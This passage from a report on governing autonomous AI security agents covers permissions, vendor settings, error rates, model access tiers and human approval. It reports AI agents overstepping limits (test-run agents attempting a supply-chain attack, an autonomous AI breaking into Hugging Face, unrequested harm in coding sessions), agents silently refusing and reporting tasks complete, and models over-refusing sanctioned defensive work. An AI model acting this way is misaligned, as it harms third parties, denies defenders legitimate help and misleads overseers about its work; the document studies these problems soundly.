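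To enforce the ransomware row, the company would give the agent its own identity, with permission only to read the relevant logs and to isolate computers in the laptop and desktop groups. If the agent also removes phishing emails, it needs a second identity for that work, and it must not be able to choose which identity it uses. Otherwise it would have the permissions of both jobs while doing either one.

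The cap is harder to enforce, because a permission usually allows or refuses an action without counting how often it has happened. A small program between the agent and the endpoint product could count requests and hold the sixth until the incident lead approves it. It could also store the credential so that the agent never sees it. The NCSC recommends proxies that add credentials in this way and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, prefers credentials that expire quickly.

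These checks have to run on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some systems check permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on the result. An agent that started on the 20th might still be allowed to isolate finance laptops when payroll begins on the 28th.

The NCSC also says that agents should always run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which networks and resources they can reach, with connections denied by default where possible. A sandbox helps to keep the ransomware agent away from other people's systems, because the agent needs to contact little more than the log system and the endpoint product's management interface. But it could disconnect every computer in the company through that interface, so only narrow permissions protect the company's own systems.

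Finally, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" at once, which may mean cutting the agent's network access and its link to the model as well as stopping the program. Switching off a security agent during an attack removes a defence, so an intruder would have a reason to trigger the switch. The company should decide beforehand who may use it, who will then isolate machines by hand, and who will release those that the agent has already isolated.

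### Settings in Microsoft Defender and Darktrace

Few companies build such controls from scratch. Most use the vendor's settings, which may not match the row the company wrote.

Microsoft Defender includes a feature called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from devices, accounts, email and other services into a single incident, identifies which assets the attacker controls, and contains them. It can disable an account or make protected computers refuse traffic from a suspicious device. It can also isolate a device, though Microsoft still labels this capability a preview. The isolation is time-limited and keeps the device connected to required security services, and staff can end it once they finish investigating.

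Customers can exempt accounts, network addresses and groups of devices from autonomous response. Microsoft's *Create and manage device groups* explains that a computer's name, domain or tags can determine which group it belongs to, so a billing server named TEST-04 could easily end up in a group meant for test machines.

Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists several "Semi" automation levels for these groups, the strictest of which requires approval for all remediation actions. However, Microsoft's configuration instructions state that attack disruption can act without manual approval at the Semi level, so an administrator who chooses the strictest one for servers could wrongly expect to approve every action first. To exempt the servers, the administrator has to choose "No automated response", which also ends automated investigation on them.

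Neither page describes a level at which attack disruption waits for approval, or a way for the customer to cap the number of machines. The invented company would have to exempt its servers and have someone isolate them by hand after an alert, which is L1, not the L2 listed in its row. It should correct the row so that the chief operating officer doesn't believe in a control that doesn't exist.

Microsoft advises against exclusions, and the arithmetic partly supports this. It says that it maintains a confidence level of at least 99% for containment actions, based on its own production data. If an alert on the billing server really is 99% likely to be an attack, isolating the server costs $400,000 and avoids an average loss of $990,000, so exempting it would be a mistake. An exclusion makes sense if isolation could do more harm than the attack, as with the tank alarm, or if the company has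 reason to think that the product is less accurate on its own systems. The 99% is an average that has not been independently checked, and it might not hold for a server during Saturday's migration. The approval requirement for servers is therefore a cautious starting point, and the company should eventually drop it if the product builds a good record.

Defender also illustrates the gap between access and authority. Its identity protection component disables accounts on a company's own network through a sensor on the domain controller. By default, the sensor acts as LocalSystem, an account with almost unlimited rights on that machine, which is far more than it needs to disable a suspicious account. Customers can change the default, and Microsoft tells them to check that the account they use has the necessary permissions. Microsoft also warns that other software may undo Defender's actions.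 For example, a script that makes sure all current employees have working accounts could re-enable one that Defender has just disabled.

Darktrace offers a more direct choice. In Human Confirmation mode, its product proposes an action and a person approves it, which corresponds to L2. In autonomous mode, the product acts alone, within any limits the customer has set. Darktrace says that many customers start with confirmation and switch to full autonomy within weeks. Confirmation only works if somebody is available to give it, and Darktrace describes an attack in the early hours that succeeded because, it suggests, nobody was. Darktrace sells autonomy, so it has an interest in both claims, though the second is hard to dispute.

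Darktrace's actions range from blocking one kind of connection to quarantining the whole device, and one option lets the product choose among them. A row that permits "Darktrace response" without specifying which actions would allow all of these. Darktrace can also trigger actions in other products, including Defender. Microsoft's exclusions apply to actions triggered by attack disruption, so they may not cover those that Darktrace triggers. A company using both should therefore exclude the tank alarm in each, then test whether either product can still isolate it through the other.

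### Who can give the mandate?

Microsoft's list of roles that can configure attack disruption includes helpdesk administrators and security operators. People in these roles can change the settings but may not have the authority to accept the consequences.

The security team's budget would cover none of the $400,000 cost of isolating the billing server. A SOC manager who accepts the risk alone is committing other departments' money, and may misjudge the risk in either direction. A manager who expects to be blamed for a breach but not for late invoices will isolate too readily, while one who has been shouted at over an outage will hesitate too long.

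The security vendor Vijilan argues in *Governing Autonomous Response* that switching on autonomous response is an executive decision to accept risk, "not an engineering toggle". Executive approval seems right for the billing server but excessive for a meeting-room computer. Companies already set spending limits that let a manager sign for $5,000 but not for $400,000, and they could apply the same limits to mandates. The matrix's sample row makes the SOC manager accountable for isolation. That would be reasonable for the invented company's laptops, where a faulty detection can cost at most $4,000 a day.

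The row names the chief operating officer because of the servers. When the on-call lead approves isolating the billing server at two in the morning, the lead commits the company to a $400,000 outage. The chief operating officer has to delegate that power explicitly, or the lead will either act without authority or spend the night trying to reach someone who has it. A chief information security officer could also give the mandate if the board had delegated the power to accept outages. In a small firm, the owner can settle all of this in one conversation.

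The accountable executive should also let the departments that bear the consequences, such as finance and facilities, object before the decision, and should record why any objection was overruled. These departments don't each need a veto, since fifty departments with vetoes would exempt everything from autonomous response.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* gives a useful checklist from the NCSC's May 2026 advice. Before deployment, an organisation should know who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. These may be five different people. The checklist doesn't specify how senior the owner must be, so an organisation could name someone for every role and still have nobody with the authority to accept an outage.

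Sometimes nobody has made the decision. Attack disruption is part of Defender, and a customer that wants to opt out completely has to open a support case and explain why. A company with the right licences and settings may therefore already have autonomous response without any executive having discussed it. The first rows of a matrix should record what the installed products can do today, even if that is more than anyone intended.

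### When a managed provider acts

Many organisations already let a managed security provider act on their systems under contract. Customers of the security company Sophos choose between two modes. According to Sophos, its analysts need written authorisation before they respond in Collaborate mode. In Authorize mode, they contain the threat first and inform the customer afterwards. A customer that chooses Collaborate can also tick a box that lets the analysts act as they would in Authorize mode if they phone every listed contact and get no acknowledgement.

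The analysts are people, so their work isn't strictly autonomous response, but the customer is in much the same position because nobody on its staff approves individual actions. If a provider later gives some of those actions to an AI agent, the customer's earlier consent might appear to cover the agent too. The contract should specify whether only analysts may take pre-approved actions.

Authority can also grow after the customer has signed. Sophos lists the actions its analysts may take, and which ones are available depends on the technologies the customer has connected. When it added response actions for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's email and office service, Sophos said that customers could enable them within minutes. Analysts working in Authorize mode would then use them immediately when needed. By enabling them, an administrator could extend an executive's old decision about laptops to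 the whole company's email accounts. Adding new integrations to the events that reopen a row would be sensible.

Sophos also lets managed service providers choose a mode, so a small firm that buys its security through such a provider may never have seen the choice.

### Systems that belong to someone else

An organisation can delegate only the rights it has. If a visiting contractor's laptop shows signs of ransomware, the company may refuse its traffic and remove it from the office network. It can't authorise an agent to delete files on that laptop, or to disable the contractor's account at another firm. When an attack comes from a device Microsoft's product doesn't manage, the product stays within this limit by having the computers it protects block the device's network address.

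The same limit applies to the attacker's equipment. A server that sends malicious traffic may belong to a hospital whose defences failed, so an agent that took it offline would harm a second victim. Rented machines, cloud services and computers that belong to a subsidiary are less clear, and the company may have to read its contracts before it assigns them to a row.

An agent may still be able to reach other people's systems even if its written permissions leave them out. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports on a British government-backed safety assessment, published in July 2026, which found 19 instances across 10 test runs in which AI agents took autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent attempted a supply chain attack on an open-source software project, which would have reached the project's users through its code. The attempt failed, and the researchers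 found no evidence of harm. These were test runs rather than defensive products in use, so the count can't show how often a security agent would act outside its permissions. The findings do support the NCSC's advice to deny network connections by default. The NCSC also encourages organisations to label their agents' outgoing traffic so that recipients can identify whose agent sent it.

Cyber Shield, the NCSC's national defence plan, would have to work within the same limit across a whole country. The NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology want AI agents to defend government networks and critical infrastructure. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would detect and contain attacks. Conventus Law, summarising the proposal, says the agents would work under the control and authority of their owners, inside and outside government. A water company's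 agents, for example, would then act on that company's systems under its mandate.

Other descriptions are less clear about who decides. The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops* quotes the plan as saying agents would run operations "on behalf of the country". According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, owners, government bodies or regulators could set the agents' limits. If a regulator's limits allowed an agent to isolate a water company's pump controller but the company's own limits didn't, someone would have to decide which limits applied, and the company would have to deal with any stopped pump.

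The agents would also share what they learn, so that one organisation's agent could contain a threat that another's had discovered. This would be valuable when the discovery was right, but a false positive could disconnect machines at dozens of organisations, each acting under its own valid authority.

The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities doesn't exist yet, and that the NCSC gave no timeline for the programme. The NCSC expects significant challenges in delivering it. The NCSC also co-wrote the international guidance of May 2026, under which organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a limit that would exclude defending a water supply.

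Computer Weekly collected doubts from four people at security companies. Michael Adjej of Illumio said old equipment and slow patching would keep defence from running at machine speed, and many public bodies might struggle to sustain the cost. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked what would happen to the weaknesses the agents found. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse pointed out that many organisations are breached through weak passwords and poor configuration, which a national fleet of agents might not flag. Pete Luban of AttackIQ thought the hardest part would be getting government and industry to share intelligence in a way both trust. All four companies sell security products or services, but the objections are practical and fit the NCSC's own caution. Adjej also asked for more detail on governance, though none of the four discussed who would have the final say over an agent's action.

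## What must the vendor supply besides the product's capability?

The chief operating officer who signs the ransomware row accepts up to five isolations per incident without approval, and up to $10,000 of mistakes per quarter before anyone reopens the decision. To judge whether those limits are sensible, the officer has to know how often the product isolates the wrong computer and how hard that is to undo. The vendor usually knows this first, because it tested the product and sees how it performs at other customers, so the customer has to guess unless the vendor shares what it knows.

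| What the vendor supplies | Decision that becomes guesswork without it |
| --- | --- |
| Error rates for each action | Whether the system may isolate servers as well as laptops |
| Conditions of the tests | Whether those error rates apply to this company at all |
| Known failure modes | When to require approval, such as during a migration |
| Side effects of each action | Which machines to exempt |
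| Safe default settings | What to change before the product goes live |
| Rollback and stop controls | How many machines the system may isolate before the help desk can't keep up |
| Usable logs | Whether to renew the row when it expires |
| Notice of changes | When to reopen the decision early |

### From false alarms to wrongful isolations

Suppose a vendor advertises 99% specificity, meaning that its product ignores 99% of harmless events. If the product examines 10,000 harmless events a day, it raises about 100 false alarms. If it also catches five real attacks that day, about 5% of its alarms are real, as in the earlier example of the billing server.

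The customer might now expect 100 wrongful isolations a day, but the number depends on what the product does after it raises an alarm. A day at the invented company might go like this:

- A backup script sets off 42 of the false alarms on just two computers, so the 100 alarms concern only 60 computers.
- The product investigates all 60 and clears 45.
- It is confident enough to act on four of the remaining 15.
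- It blocks a single connection on two of those and isolates the other two.

The result is two wrongful isolations. A product with the same specificity would make 60 if it isolated every flagged computer, and could make more than 100 if a false alarm about a stolen administrator account led it to isolate every computer the account had used. Specificity also excludes wrongful isolations that begin with a correct alarm, such as when the product detects a real intruder but disconnects the wrong machine.

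The customer needs to know how many actions were right and wrong for each kind of action and each kind of asset. A rate such as "two isolations a day" isn't enough, because isolating two laptops costs $400, while isolating the billing server twice costs $800,000.

Some researchers now measure actions directly. *OpenSec* (2026), which tests AI models as incident responders, counts a false positive when a model takes a containment action against something harmless. Its false positive rate is the share of simulated incidents with at least one such mistake, so an incident with one wrongful isolation counts the same as an incident with fifty. *OpenSec* therefore also reports the ratio of wrong to correct containment actions.

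*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives an example of such figures from a simulation with 73 attack cases over two days. A language model's verdicts could trigger isolation without approval whenever its confidence was at least 0.8. The system took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless targets, such as an engineer working on an incident. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced this to 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were mistaken. The higher threshold therefore prevented 0.7 mistaken actions a day, but also 1.3 correct ones.

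In the same simulation, automatic containment was faster than human review, with a median of 8.9 minutes instead of 28.7, but it contained only 17 attacks, while the human reviewers contained 32. This is a more serious problem than the wrongful isolations, and counting those would not reveal it. The system also closed any alert that the model judged harmless, and some of those alerts were attacks. Closing an alert is an action too, so the vendor should give an error rate for it.

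Microsoft's figure of at least 99% for containment actions is a much stronger claim than 99% specificity. If 99% of isolations are correct, one in a hundred is wrong, whereas at 99% specificity about 95 of every hundred alarms in the example are false. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* argues that the Microsoft figure is a confidence threshold for the detectors' output and doesn't measure how often the whole process isolates the wrong machine. If so, the earlier calculation that favoured isolating the billing server rests on a figure that may not reflect how often isolations are correct. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing how many isolations customers reversed as mistakes.

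### Side effects, rollback and defaults

"Isolate" means different things in different products, so the vendor has to say whether an isolated laptop can still receive updates, whether internet phone calls still work and how long the isolation lasts. The customer can then see, for example, that isolating a help desk laptop would also cut off the person who releases wrongly isolated machines.

A vendor that promises staff can undo an action should give similar detail. Microsoft says a customer's security team can undo every automatic action that attack disruption takes. For its endpoint product more broadly, it says staff can undo most kinds of remediation, but nothing done through Live Response, a feature for running commands on a machine remotely. The vendor should also say how long it takes to release 500 computers, because a help desk that has to release them one at a time could need all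 day.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a proposed design for a security agent, classifies every available action by how reversible it is. The agent must write a rollback script for each action it proposes, and the system attaches the script to the incident ticket. The system also tests containment on a simplified copy of the network to look for failures that would spread. Both are useful, but a newly generated script may be as wrong as the isolation it is meant to reverse. The network copy will miss the warehouse's dependence on invoices unless the customer has recorded it. Before going live, the customer should isolate a spare laptop, release it and try the stop control, timing each step.

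Switching everything off by default may be unsafe. When Microsoft introduced automatic containment of compromised user accounts, it described the feature as "on by default" and said this would help small businesses that lack security expertise. Such a business might never find the setting to turn it on, and with the figures used here, isolating its laptops saves money even when only one alert in 20 is real. For servers, it makes sense to keep automatic actions off until someone has reviewed the servers. The vendor should show the customer at installation which actions are on, because nobody at the customer has approved them yet.

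Logs then show whether those settings work. In TechRadar, the Mondoo co-founder argues that an agent's log should give the time of every command and the state of the system before and after it, so that responders needn't ask the agent to reconstruct events from memory. The customer must also be able to search and keep the log. If it shows only that the product isolated 40 computers last quarter, the chief operating officer can't tell whether the mistakes among them cost $400 or $8,000. Whitehouse (2026) makes a related demand in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, saying that all network device makers must now implement the NCSC's guidance on forensics and monitoring.

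### When the model or the product changes

A new AI model is a reason to revisit the decision in the ransomware row, but the deploying organisation can only do so if the vendor tells it that the model has changed. The vendor may not notice the change either. OpenAI offers its advanced cyber models under a name that ends in "latest". OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* describes this name as an alias and says its default version was GPT-5.6-Cyber. If a security vendor builds on such an alias, its product can start using a different model without any change to the vendor's code. Error rates measured before the switch would then describe a model that the product no longer uses.

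Building on a fixed version avoids the surprise only until the vendor retires that version. For instance, OpenAI plans to remove an older cyber model from its API on 1 February 2027 and has told customers to move before then.

The product can also gain new actions while the model stays the same. Microsoft, for example, added device isolation to its attack disruption feature. A customer that had accepted the risk of disabled accounts could now lose the use of its computers too, and accepting that risk is a separate decision. A change can also cause disruption without involving AI, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024.

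Customers cannot reasonably demand a month's notice of every change, because detection rules have to reach them quickly when attackers adopt a new technique. Releasing these rules gradually helps, since a faulty one then reaches fewer customers before the vendor notices. New actions and new models are rarer and can usually wait. A useful notice of these changes would compare the old and new versions on the same test cases, and the customer could keep a new action off until it had reviewed the results.

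### Trial running

In a trial run, the system records what it would have done without doing it. Microsoft calls this audit mode and uses it to validate detectors before broad release. Mondoo's co-founder says in TechRadar that customers also run autonomous remediation "in observation" because they worry about what happens if something goes wrong.

Each entry should give the machine, the proposed action, the evidence and the system's confidence. Every week, someone at the customer checks what was actually happening. A program that copied passwords may turn out to be the new password manager, and a laptop the system proposed to isolate may have been running payroll. The customer learns how many wrongful isolations to expect and which of its own labels are missing. The vendor learns which legitimate software looks like an attack, and can correct the product for everyone who uses that software.

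An error-free trial is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If all 60 isolations a system proposes are correct, its true error rate could still be nearly 5%, because a product with that rate has about a 1-in-20 chance of getting 60 in a row right. A month-long trial might produce only three proposals to isolate servers. The trial also has to include a payroll run and, ideally, a migration, because mistakes are most likely and most harmful on those days.

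A trial run also can't show side effects, because the system only proposes actions and doesn't carry them out. If it proposes isolating the same laptop every five minutes, the customer has to count that as one isolation, since in real use the first would have taken effect. To find missed attacks, someone has to review a sample of the alerts for which the system proposed no action.

With the invented figures, a trial that covers a hundred laptop alerts also gives up $230,000 of net savings unless staff contain the attacks by hand. This is a reason to keep the trial short for laptops and make it much longer for servers.

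Another customer's results are only a rough guide, partly because companies receive different kinds of alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an investigating agent on 794 cases, and the agent correctly rejected 73.4% of false alarms. The rate was 61.0% for alerts about password guessing and 82.7% for alerts about misconfigured systems. If password guessing made up 80% of one company's false alarms and misconfiguration the rest, the agent would fail to reject about 35 of every hundred. At a company with the opposite mix, it would fail to reject about 22.

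Whether an automated response saves money also depends on how often real attacks occur. In the example with 99% specificity, five attacks a day made about 5% of alarms real. If another company used the same product but had only one attack every ten days, about 0.1% of its alarms would be real. That is below the 0.4% threshold for isolating a laptop, so it would lose money on a policy that saves the first company money. A vendor can help by reporting results from customers with similar systems, but a trial on the customer's own network is still better evidence.

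### When the vendor withholds the capability

Vendors sometimes withhold a capability because they can't tell whether the customer is entitled to use it. An analyst who asks an AI model how a malicious program steals passwords may word the question exactly as a thief would. This concern grew in 2026 as models became better at hacking. Fortune (2026) reported on a draft blog post in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warned of coming models that could exploit vulnerabilities far faster than defenders could respond.

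OpenAI and Anthropic now apply their strictest safeguards to ordinary customers and relax them for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access, Blue and Red, while Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three.

| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level for most defenders | Blue, for work such as malware analysis and incident response | Defense Access, for similar work |
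| Levels for offensive testing | Red, for organisations | Red Team Access, and Specialized Access for critical systems such as power grids, both for organisations |
| Proof from individuals | Identity check, paid plan, physical security key | Government photo ID, possibly a live selfie |
| Proof from organisations | Information about their security work, intended use and identity | Legal name, address, registration number, description of the work and a statement that required security controls are in place |
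| Use in products for customers | Separate partner programme | Separate approval for each product or service |

Red Team Access requires more. An in-house team must show evidence of the organisation's security programme, such as a current security certificate, and of its own skill, such as testing qualifications or a redacted report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation comes closest to checking a mandate, but it is still the customer's own statement. Neither company could know from an application whether the chief operating officer has agreed to let an agent isolate the billing server. Vetting shows who the customer is and what it says it will do, but the customer must still decide what its agent may do.

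Ordinary triage doesn't need this approval. Anthropic says its generally available models can review security alerts but warns that its safety classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. An agent might therefore sort the alert from the accountant's laptop but fail when it examines the suspicious program.

### What the restrictions prevent and what they cost

The restrictions have a large effect on what the models will do. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0% of requests for advanced work such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue. The test covers offensive techniques, so Blue may still be useful for investigating an attack. Physical keys, expiring credentials and monitoring should also make it harder for a thief to misuse an approved defender's account.

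These measures can't stop attackers who use other models, and vetting customers doesn't prevent accidents at the model maker. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) attributes the attack to OpenAI's own tools.

The same attack shows that safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's responders wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the attacker's commands to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. They then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model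 ready before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards.

Applying for access after an attack starts would be too late. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days and those for Red Team Access within two weeks, or longer when demand is high. Some defenders have had to wait for reasons unrelated to their work. The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks* reported in May 2026 that euro area banks had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model, while large US banks were already using it to find weaknesses. Anthropic has since opened applications more widely, but it still considers an organisation's legal environment and whom its work ultimately serves.

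Telling the model that the work is authorised may not help either. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending computers in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall and 34.3% of those for malware analysis. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention from requests on the same tasks, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the statement itself seems to have increased refusals. The models dated from 2024, and the rates may be very different now. But anyone can type such a statement, so it is weak evidence of authorisation, which is a good reason to verify accounts instead.

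*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the technical substance of a request by weighing how much it would help an attacker against how much it would help a defender. This might have let Hugging Face analyse its logs without any application, since explaining an attack that has already happened gives an attacker little. The approach is less useful for a request to build a working exploit, which could help both sides a great deal, so identity checks still seem necessary there.

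The worst outcome for autonomous response is a refusal that nobody notices. A person can rephrase a question that the model refuses, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent could fail silently and report the task as complete. The customer therefore has to ask whether a refusal makes the product call a person, fall back on a fixed playbook or stop.

Access can also change while a product is in use. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI lists the newer GPT-6.1 Sol with standard safeguards at that level, so upgrading the model could make a product refuse more often. If an organisation exceeds Anthropic's limit of 75 users for Red Team Access, for example by adding one contractor during an incident, it loses its special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

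Anthropic accepts security vendors' applications to build these models into defensive products only if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. This makes misuse harder, but it also prevents customers from reading the model's full reasoning after the product wrongly isolates a system. The vendor therefore has to provide its own record of the evidence and the action.

### How much should vendors keep secret?

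A vendor could argue that detailed disclosure helps attackers, who can also read the documentation, and for some details this is clearly right. An intruder who knew a detector's exact threshold could stay just below it. One who knew the invented company's cap could set off alarms on five unimportant laptops, then encrypt the rest before the on-call lead could respond.

Most of what the customer needs is less sensitive. An intruder gains little from knowing that one server isolation in eight is wrongful, or that releasing a laptop takes ten minutes. Microsoft already publishes its default criticality levels and explains how to exempt assets from autonomous response. Failure modes are harder to disclose safely, because a statement such as "The product misses ransomware that encrypts files slowly" helps attackers as well as customers. A confidentiality agreement gives only limited protection,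 since an attacker may be able to buy the product. The vendor can still recommend a safeguard, such as adding another detection tool on file servers, without publishing the exact speed below which the product misses the ransomware.

Published error rates soon stop applying because customers change the settings, but that doesn't justify giving no figure at all. Vendors should therefore publish the settings used in the test alongside the results. They can also report results from customers' real configurations, including how often staff released an isolated machine because the alarm was false.

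Vendors sometimes supply the information after the product. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026 with several test results and said that a system card, its report on a model's capabilities and safety, would follow. A customer can leave new functions in trial mode while it waits. If a security vendor won't disclose its error rate for isolating servers, even in confidence, the customer can keep that action at L2 and count the mistakes itself.

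## When should a person approve an action, and what does waiting cost?

If server isolation stays at L2, a person has to approve every request, and the attacker carries on while the request waits. A quick, attentive approver can prevent a $400,000 mistake with little delay, but the delay brings no benefit if the approver is asleep or approves everything without reading it.

### What an attacker gains from a delay

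*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) counts the time that attacks take among the defender's advantages. An intruder on the accountant's laptop still has to find other machines, steal credentials and reach something worth encrypting. The defender loses some of that time while an approval request sits unread.

AI is probably shortening the time defenders have to act. In September 2026, the NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that AI-enabled attacks would grow while automated defences struggled to keep pace. At that point, nobody had yet seen attacks rise to match the record rate of software patches (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap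 AI models with agents designed for penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find weaknesses. The NCSC warns that these tools can find within minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years (UA.News, *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks*).

That evidence concerns how quickly attackers get in. For approvals, the time an intruder then takes to reach a second machine matters more. CircleID's *UK Unveils AI Cyber Shield to Counter Machine-Speed Digital Threats* relays an official warning that attacks that once took weeks could take minutes, but the warning describes a possibility, not a measured change.

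Better figures exist for defenders. Lemon found that scoping or containing a threat often takes hours. In the simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, human review added about 20 minutes to the median.

Waiting for approval is worthwhile only if the approver catches enough mistakes. As before, *p* is the probability that the attack is real and *C* is the cost of isolation. Let *D* be the extra loss if a real attack continues during the wait, and *h* the share of mistaken requests that the approver refuses. On average, requiring approval saves (1 − *p*) × *C* × *h* and costs *p* × *D*. The figures below are invented and assume a 30-minute wait.

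| | Laptop | Billing server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a real attack (*p*) | 5% | 50% |
| Cost of isolation (*C*) | $200 | $400,000 |
| Extra loss during the wait (*D*) | $50,000, because the intruder reaches another laptop | $100,000 |
| Average cost of waiting | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| Average saving if the approver catches every mistake | $190 | $200,000 |
| Share of mistakes the approver must catch to break even | Approval can't break even | 25% |

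Waiting for approval on the laptop loses money even if the approver catches every mistake. On the server, the approver has to catch at least a quarter of the mistakes to justify the wait. A faster approver can catch fewer. If the on-call lead answers in five minutes instead of 30, and the loss grows steadily, the required share falls to about 4%.

The calculation leaves out the approver's wages and assumes that the approver never refuses a correct isolation. Wrongly refusing to isolate the billing server could cost up to $1 million, so an approver who refuses requests out of caution may do more harm than one who approves them all.

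### Twelve hours of approvals a day

Suppose the system sends 240 requests a day and a careful decision on each takes three minutes. One approver on an eight-hour shift can decide 160, so the backlog grows by 80 a day. After five days, 400 requests are waiting, which is 20 hours of work.

The approver can prevent a queue by spending no more than two minutes on each request. An on-call lead with an hour a day to spare from other work would have 15 seconds for each, enough to do little more than identify the machine.

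Reviewing 80 requests a day takes only four hours in total, but requests come in bursts, so one approver on each of three shifts can still fall behind. If an outbreak produces 40 requests within a few minutes, the last one waits about two hours, and delay does the most harm during an outbreak. Covering every shift, including weekends and holidays, also takes at least five people.

A company can shorten the queue more cheaply by asking for fewer approvals. If 200 of the 240 requests are for laptops that the system may isolate without approval, the remaining 40 take two hours to review. The company can also have the product combine all the requests from one incident into a single plan, such as "isolate these six laptops, disable this account and leave the billing server connected". The approver can then consider the whole attack and make one decision.

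### Do approvers catch mistakes?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or to assume nothing is wrong because the machine has raised no alarm. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people did a simulated flying task with or without an automated aid. People using the aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while those working without one missed 3%. In a SOC, the equivalent mistake would be overlooking an attack because the product hadn't flagged it. An approval step can't prevent that, because the product never sends a request for approval.

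A larger experiment tested human approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user before running a command. Its newer "auto mode" uses a separate classifier to check each command and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

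The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An approver who spends three minutes on each request finishes the fiftieth after two and a half hours.

The humans caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, but a person would have had to read every prompt. With the invented figures for the billing server, a 13.6% catch rate is well below the 25% needed to justify a 30-minute wait, although it would justify a five-minute one.

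Anthropic sells the product that did well in its test. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than an incident lead deciding whether to stop a company's invoices. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

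Real reviewers seem to change in a similar way over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public software projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

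The AI-written code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. The increase in approvals was largest among reviewers who also commented less. This suggests that they were reading less closely, though people also have less to comment on when code is good. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours over the same period, so a team can have a longer queue even while it scrutinises code less.

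Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), an analysis of the same reviewer data, proposes detecting the change from the style of reviewers' comments. That won't help much with an approver who only clicks a button. A company could instead copy the design of Anthropic's experiment and occasionally send the on-call lead a false request to isolate an important server, set up so that approving it does nothing. The refusal rate would give the company its own estimate of *h*. The vendor would have to build this function, and the company would have to use the result to improve its process, not to punish the lead.

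The information in the request matters too. If it gives only a machine's name and "high severity", without the vendor's evidence or the company's context, the lead is guessing, but the log will still show that the lead approved the action. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* attributes a similar concern to Ben Green, who examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms in 2022 and argued that such oversight mostly serves to shift blame onto whoever gave approval.

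### How oversight changes with experience

People who approve fewer actions may still be supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models to see how much independence users allow. Some came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. The rest came from its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents and where Anthropic could see only individual actions.

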